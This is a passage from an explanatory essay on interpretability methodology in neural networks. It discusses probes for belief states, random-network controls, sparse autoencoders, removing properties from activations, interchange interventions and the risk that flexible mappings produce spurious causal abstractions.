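These small networks were trained on the process itself. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six ordinary language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by HMMs. They designed 30 of the 40 HMMs for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen those 30 in training. A model therefore had to infer both the process and its current state from the prompt.

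Linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. In two of the three families of HMMs where the comparison is informative, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did. In the third, this was true of only about half the HMMs. Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations for the last ten letters to match a different belief. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect.

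Much of a high R² can evidently come from a model's record of recent letters, which a probe can combine into a belief by itself. In one control, the models were given letters drawn independently of each other, so there were no hidden states to track. For most kinds of process, the probes still recovered surprisingly well what an ideal observer of the original process would have believed after the last few letters. Letters from the original process usually gave better scores, and the size of the advantage varied roughly as the theory predicted.

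### A belief or a copy of the input?

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this mistake the readout fallacy. The objection by Pimentel and colleagues applies here, since a strong enough probe can calculate the belief from a plain copy of the input. Shuffling the beliefs doesn't rule this out, because it would ruin the probe's fit even if the representation were only a copy.

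Suppose that two equally reliable thermometers read 20 and 24 degrees. The best estimate is their average, 22, which is also the best estimate for readings of 21 and 23. A layer that represents only the estimate has the same activation in both cases, while a layer that copies the readings does not. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore train a second probe, which tries to recover the input:

| What the layer contains | Probe for the estimate | Probe for the readings |
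|---|---|---|
| Both readings | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only their average | Succeeds | Fails |

A layer passes the strict test only if a probe can recover the belief from it but not the rest of the input. Since no real probe succeeds or fails completely, the benchmarks for each network are a "copycat" that passes its input on unchanged and a layer that encodes only the correct probabilities.

They applied the test to small networks that earlier researchers had said represent probabilities. In one task, a network had to estimate a quantity from two groups of 50 simulated neurons, whose reliability varied from trial to trial. In another, each group responded to a different quantity, and the network had to estimate the sum. The networks did both tasks well, and probes could recover the correct probabilities from their activations. But the input was mostly as easy to recover from those activations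 as from the copycat's. *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations* reports the same failure to compress the input.

A third task was to track a moving quantity from 40 noisy measurements. A recurrent network with only 13 units discarded some of the older measurements, but far fewer than an ideal tracker would. The correct probabilities became harder to recover as training went on. Cutting the network to five units didn't change this pattern, although the smaller network lacked the room to store enough measurements.

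The strict test may be too demanding for a language model, because keeping earlier words can help it predict later ones. Kalburge and Lengyel also describe a weaker standard, which allows a layer to keep its input as long as a linear probe can read the belief along a few directions without reading the rest. Their networks didn't meet this standard consistently either. On the task of estimating a sum, the linear probe did worse than a nonlinear one by about the same margin before and after training.

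The transformer trained on Mess3 seems to do better on the weaker standard, because a linear probe recovered the belief, and did so more accurately as training progressed. But nobody has yet run the full comparison with the copycat on this network. Kalburge and Lengyel list transformers among the networks they want to test next.

### Testing what a network learns next

Vafa and colleagues' inductive-bias probe, which they applied to Othello with random labels for boards, tests a network without reading its activations. It works on any data whose true states the researcher can calculate. For each of many rules that depend only on the state, the researcher trains a copy of the network on a few examples and checks whether its answers on new inputs also follow the state.

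For example, they trained networks on the moves of an agent along a line with five positions. From position 1, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2, so a network that generalises by position should give both sequences the same answer under every new rule. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal, but on scales where 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.48 for giving the same answers at the same position and 0.68 for distinguishing positions. An LSTM, another type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

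Unlike an ordinary probe, this test depends on how the network uses its information. But it doesn't show where or how the activations encode anything, and a poor score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network may have learned to use something easier when it was trained on the new rule.

The Othello models generalised more according to which moves were legal than according to the board position, which seems to conflict with the work on belief states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues expect a network trained on a board game to represent the board, since two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later. Both could be right, because a network could represent that difference and still not rely on it when it learns a new task.

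### Planets without Newton's law

Their best-known experiment used simulated solar systems. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million sequences. It predicted them almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how the planets move next, so these quantities are the state.

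They then trained the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the state. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. For orbits in our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

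To see what law the network seemed to follow, they trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include the distance. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true state.

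Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network uses separate rules of thumb for different data instead of one law. I think the force test is a little unfair, because a light planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. A network could therefore predict orbits almost perfectly with little information about the masses, while the comparison model received them directly. But this doesn't explain why the distance disappeared from most of the formulas, since the network had to predict positions.

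### Ordinary text has no known process

All these tests require a researcher to know the hidden states, but nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text. In theory, a generalised HMM can describe any set of token sequences, but it may need infinitely many states, so researchers can't use the theory to derive a pattern to look for. Shai, Marzen and colleagues used processes with three to five states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. They expect that a model of real text would have to compress its beliefs, but they don't know what it would leave out. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which maps language models' beliefs as curved surfaces, is also limited in scope, as it covers only numerical data.

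Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used data closer to real text and added a hidden process to it. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder features. The features were arranged in a ring, and the process either kept the same feature, with probability 0.95, or moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea could calculate the ideal observer's beliefs from the steered model's token probabilities. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

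A linear probe recovered the beliefs from this transformer with an R² of 0.49, but it reached 0.41 on a control network trained on text that jumped between the eight features in any order. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current feature, and only the difference of 0.08 can reflect the order of the ring.

Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight features, and the averages formed a ring in the correct order. This was partly an artefact, because just after a switch the activations still carry traces of the previous feature. That feature is always a neighbour, so the averages of neighbours move closer together. Jerpelea removed this effect by using only the text before the first switch in each document. The ring disappeared from the first two principal components, but a direct search for a circle still found one. The true order fitted best out of all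 2,520 possible ring arrangements, but it did not fit unusually well in the control networks.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in a language model's activations on ordinary web text. Levinson grouped related features from a sparse autoencoder and kept 13 groups whose combined activations seemed to fill a triangle or a pyramid, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. If the position inside the shape is a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one set of examples, compared with none of three groups of random features.

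That comparison is weaker than it looks because there were few random groups. If all 16 groups had been equally likely to pass, the five that passed would all have been real ones about 29% of the time. Several features together can also predict better than one without representing a belief. One of the five groups, which seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, had the highest steering score, 0.42, but a random group reached 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says that confirming it would take text with known hidden states.

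Researchers can also derive the expected structure from statistics they count in real text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. They proved that this regularity arranges the months in a circle in simple word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. They also found the predicted shapes in large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. They explain this by a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects which other words appear near each month. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry, including those between musical chords.

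These predictions don't require a model of how text is generated, but they cover less than a belief state does, because they describe how a network arranges the months but not which month it infers from a particular passage. The researcher also has to choose a family of words and find a symmetry in its statistics, which is much easier for months than for a concept without a name.

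## Testing a structure that a method has found

Schouten and Bloem were looking for a representation of truth in a model's activations when they found a direction that ran from unpleasant events to pleasant ones. They named it after reading the items at its two ends. The direction could still have been a coincidence, a pattern in the text that any network would preserve, or information that the model carries but never uses. A researcher can check these possibilities in that order, which runs roughly from least to most work. The last check is whether a different structure would fit just as well.

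### Exploring on one dataset and confirming on another

Testing every feature in a dictionary produces false findings. If a researcher tests 16,000 features that have nothing to do with pleasantness at the 1% level, about 160 will pass by chance. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false finding at 5%, each feature would have to pass at 0.05 / 16,000, or about 0.000003. With a threshold that strict, the researcher would also miss many weak but real effects.

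A second dataset removes most of the false findings without such an extreme threshold. Suppose that 40 of the features really do track pleasantness, and that they always pass the test:

| Stage | Real features | Chance findings |
|---|---|---|
| In the dictionary | 40 | 0 |
| Pass at 1% on the first dataset | 40 | about 160 |
| Pass at 1% again on the second | 40 | about 2 |

The second dataset also gives an unbiased estimate of the size of an effect. With 100 texts and 16,000 unrelated features, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.4 by chance, and that feature's correlation would average zero on new texts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists using the same data to select and measure an effect among the errors that inflated correlations between brain and behaviour in neuroscience.

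Before opening the second dataset, the researcher writes the structure down as a hypothesis. It should specify the layer and the direction, describe the property clearly enough for someone who has never seen the scores to label new texts, and state which result would count against it. Once the new texts are labelled, the researcher can test the hypothesis with an ordinary probe, adding a control task if the probe is flexible enough to memorise the labels.

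It helps to test both the original direction, refitting only its threshold, and a new probe trained on the new labels. If only the new probe works, the activations contain information about pleasantness, but the method had found something else.

The new data should also be of a different kind from the old. Two random halves of one dataset share the same accidental correlations. If the unpleasant events happened to have longer descriptions, a direction that actually tracks sentence length would seem to track unpleasantness in both halves. Garg's "smaller than" statements showed that a supposed truth probe did not track truth, because they reversed a cue that the original data had left unchanged.

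While searching for a structure, a researcher can try every layer and any number of clusters, as long as they don't look at the second dataset. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because exploration is meant to generate hypotheses.

### Repeating the search on a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had left out the correction for multiple tests to show what happens without it.

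*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% level, and a probe did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove correlations this weak, but not a probe score that is truly above chance. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews.

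The remedy is to run the whole method on random networks too, and to compare the trained network with them instead of with guessing. With B random networks, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If a trained network beats all 100 random ones, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. Reaching the corrected threshold of 0.000003 would take about 320,000 random networks, so this test is practical for a few written hypotheses but not for the first pass through a dictionary.

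The paper applies the test to three familiar probing results:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Every layer did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random networks. The later layers did show a rising advantage.
- **Word classes in BERT.** Only the middle layers remained above the random networks.
- **The location of places in Pythia-160M.** This test kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers improved the prediction slightly instead, and the final ones were clearly better than their random counterparts.

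A layer that fails this test may still contain the property. For example, the embeddings already contain much of the information about word classes, and random layers preserve it. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add, which is usually what researchers mean when they say a network has learned a representation.

Different controls leave different things intact:

| Control | What it preserves | What it can rule out |
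|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The text and the architecture | Structure that needs no training |
| Trained embeddings, other layers random | Also what the model has learned about single tokens | Structure that comes from single tokens |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances, and everything that a linear probe can read | Claims about particular neurons that hold equally for any other axes |
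| Labels shuffled | The activations | A method flexible enough to fit anything |

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

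1. The ordinary trained model.
2. A model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each table of weights.
3. The same, but with the trained embeddings left in place.
4. The model as it was before its first training step.
5. The trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time.

A language model named 100 features from each autoencoder. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the name to classify whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noisy inputs scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for small models. Other common measures, including explained variance, were also often similar for the trained and random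 versions.

One possible reason is that text is already sparse, and random layers preserve this. If an input is 2 times a direction for "tax", multiplying it by a random table of weights W gives 2 times a new direction, W · tax. An autoencoder can find the new direction as easily as the old one, and its feature will be active on the same texts. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, but small simulations by Heap and colleagues suggest that random nonlinear layers may preserve sparsity too, or even increase it. They leave open whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more.

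They did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is low when the feature is active on only a few. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more than one word. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Most of the features in random models seem to have been detectors for one token or a few.

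A feature that responds to many different words for the same idea is therefore better evidence of learning than one that is merely easy to name. Heap and colleagues leave open that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite work on chess in which autoencoders recovered meaningful structure much better from a trained network. Useful chess concepts needn't be rare in the way that words are, so a random network may have less structure to pass on.

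### Removing a property

A structure can pass both checks and still have no effect on what the network does, as in Potts's example of a unit whose activation is multiplied by zero when the output is computed. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposes removing a property from the activations and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. The paper uses this method to test, for example, whether BERT needs word classes to predict a missing word.

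One way to remove a property is to train a linear classifier for it, take the direction w that the classifier uses, scaled to length one, and subtract the part of each activation h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

If h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then h · w is 2, and h′ is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with w is zero, so that classifier can no longer detect the property. Another classifier might still detect it along a different direction, so researchers repeat the step.

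Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the model.

Removing a structure can overstate or understate how much the network uses it. The test can overstate this because the deleted directions may also carry other information, so the fair comparison is with deleting the same number of random directions. It can understate it when the network has redundant parts. Suppose that units A and B both copy an input X, and that the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting only one of them to 0 changes nothing because the other still carries the signal, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. Language models have similar backup pathways, and researchers call the resulting compensation the hydra effect.

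Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, used removal as one of four tests that they derived in advance from a theory of concepts by Jerry Fodor. They made images of shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of outline, so the parts of every concept were known. The tests were:

1. Changing a part in the image changes the name that the model gives.
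2. One classifier recognises a part in every class that contains it.
3. Removing one part from the activation leaves the others readable.
4. Removing a part reduces the model to guessing between names that depend on it.

The models did well on the first three tests and failed the causal one. The failure is hard to interpret, because Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent direction for each part and analysed mainly the output of the image encoder. They suggest that better tools for analysing a model's internal states might close the gap between the causal result and the other three. Their order of work is still a good example, because they knew what each result would mean before they ran the test.

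### Exchanging activations between inputs

Removing the structure shows only whether something breaks. Exchanging activations between two inputs tests a more specific prediction, that the network will produce a particular new answer.

Take a network that reads four items and answers whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" are both true or both false. One hypothesis is that it works out the two comparisons separately and then compares the results. Here are two inputs and an exchange between them:

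| Run | First two match | Last two match | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1: 1, 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Input 2: 4, 5, 6, 6 | No | Yes | No |
| Input 1, with the first comparison from input 2 | No | No | Yes |

The researcher runs input 2, saves the part of the activation that is supposed to hold the first comparison, and pastes it into the run on input 1. The network would normally answer "No" to both inputs, so a "Yes" after this exchange is hard to explain unless that part does hold the comparison. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges for which the network gives the predicted answer.

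If swapping internal values between inputs always has the same effect in the network as in the hypothesised algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This is a stronger claim than a probe can support, because it covers both what information the network's parts contain and how the network uses it.

### Searching for the right subspace

The comparison may not have its own neuron. Suppose a and b are the results of the first and second comparisons (1 for yes, 0 for no), and two neurons hold a + b and a − b. Input 1 gives (1, 1) and input 2 gives (1, −1). Exchanging the first neuron changes nothing, and exchanging the second turns input 1 into input 2, so neither exchange produces the predicted "Yes". But half the sum of the neurons is a, and half their difference is b. Exchanging only the half-sum gives a = 0 and b = 0 for input 1, so the neurons hold (0, 0), which is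 the state we wanted.

Distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for such combinations:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions that one of the algorithm's variables may take up.
2. Rotate the activations of both inputs with an adjustable table of weights.
3. Exchange the chosen dimensions, rotate back and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's.
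5. Measure the accuracy on pairs of inputs that played no part in the fitting.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated Geiger's experiment on the matching task, using a network with three layers of 16 units. Exchanging individual neurons generally gave the worst match. With rotations, the match was much better in the early layers but dropped substantially in the third. This suggests that the network computes the separate comparisons early and has merged them by the third layer.

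The search shares a weakness with supervised probes, though. It trains on the algorithm's answers, so a good match could partly reflect what the search has learned.

### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations pass the standard tests on a network small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs. One of several ways to do this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. These two methods have different intermediate steps, so they imply different things about what the network represents.

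They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute the exclusive-or after everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, which had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of their units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They also searched from the other direction, starting with algorithms and trying to match them to the activations. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

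When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four tasks, which gives some hope for models that do many things. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can count all the valid circuits in a language model, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at that scale should show why.

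Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter. In the network with two copies of X, "only A matters" and "only B matters" are equally simple, and both reproduce every output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this network to show what does help:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
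| Only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns can't be used to distinguish between the explanations, however much data a researcher collects. Forcing one unit at a time rules out both of the simpler explanations. A practical rule is to write down the best rival explanation and look for an intervention where it predicts a different result. For example, the pleasantness direction might instead represent politeness, which a researcher could test with events that are polite but unpleasant.

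In this example, we know where the two pathways are. In a large network, the backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, and finding the intervention that exposes it is an open problem.

Some researchers would accept several explanations of a network, as long as each one lets them predict and control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. This standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer a model, but it isn't enough to support a claim about which categories the network represents, because the competing explanations identify different categories.

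### When the mapping does the work

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations as the mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm matches almost any network. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

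If every input has its own activation, an unrestricted mapping can identify the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and return whichever activation makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The exchange then works perfectly whether or not the network runs the algorithm. Pimentel and colleagues made a similar objection to probes.

This also happens with mappings that researchers can train. On the matching task, a flexible nonlinear mapping gave a near-perfect match at every layer. This removed the drop in the third layer, which had been evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. The most flexible mapping still reached over 80% on networks with random weights.

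Sutter and colleagues then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the one that isn't the giver. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn the task, but nonlinear mappings could still align them with the algorithm. For models with random weights, the match was perfect at every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. With a linear mapping, the match roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

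The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but not that one can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. The learned mapping worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that were absent from the training sentences, so an ordinary split of the data would not have revealed the problem.

### What a restriction assumes

Researchers can respond by restricting the mapping, usually to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues accept this restriction where a researcher has reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. But that belief is a hypothesis about structure, and a test that assumes it can't also serve as evidence for it. If the test fails, that may mean only that the encoding is nonlinear, as with a failed linear probe.

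Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear mappings too permissive, while others find them needlessly strict. The paper mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form, but no pretrained large language model known to do so for a variable with a causal role. Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Both positions can be right, because it is easier to show that a network encodes a concept nonlinearly than to show that it computes with that encoding. The circular representation of the days of the week doesn't settle the question, because the circle lies in a plane that a linear mapping can pick out.

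Even linear mappings can give misleading results. In the experiments with names, they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the mappings had learned some of the task themselves. A researcher should therefore fit the same kind of mapping to random networks, and test the mapping on inputs with unfamiliar content. It also helps to compare mappings of different flexibility. A match that appears with a simple mapping, grows as the model learns and is absent from random networks is much better evidence than a perfect score from a flexible mapping, although Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this intuition formally.

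### Signs of failure and what to report

A failed test often shows what went wrong:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The structure disappears on new data | It was a chance finding or a quirk of the first dataset |
| A new probe works, but the original direction doesn't | The name doesn't fit what the method found |
| Random networks score about as well | The text or the architecture supplies the structure |
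| Removal has no more effect than deleting random directions | The network doesn't use the property, or has a backup |
| Exchanges work only with a flexible mapping | The mapping may be computing the answer |
| Repeated runs find different structures that fit equally well | The data can't tell them apart |
| No structure of the permitted kind fits well | The assumed form is wrong |

The last two rows call for opposite responses. When too many structures fit, it can help to use interventions that better distinguish between them or to narrow the set of permitted explanations. When none fits, the researcher has to widen that set. Dropping the tests that a favourite explanation fails is never a solution, because more explanations will pass if there are fewer tests.

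*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report which behaviour and inputs their claim covers, what kinds of explanation they allowed, how large the remaining error is, how much the result varies between runs, and which controls they used. If several explanations survive, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one. For a discovered structure, readers also need to know how many candidates the researcher looked at before choosing it.

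Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pleasantness direction separates new events with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the best of 100 random networks. Swapping it between prompts changes the model's continuation as predicted in 60% of cases, compared with 10% for random directions. Suppose also that a politeness direction does equally well on all of these tests. The results then support the claim that the pleasantness direction affects the output and tracks something that pleasant and polite events have in common, but not the stronger claim that the model represents pleasantness. The next dataset should include courteous insults and rude favours, where politeness and pleasantness differ.
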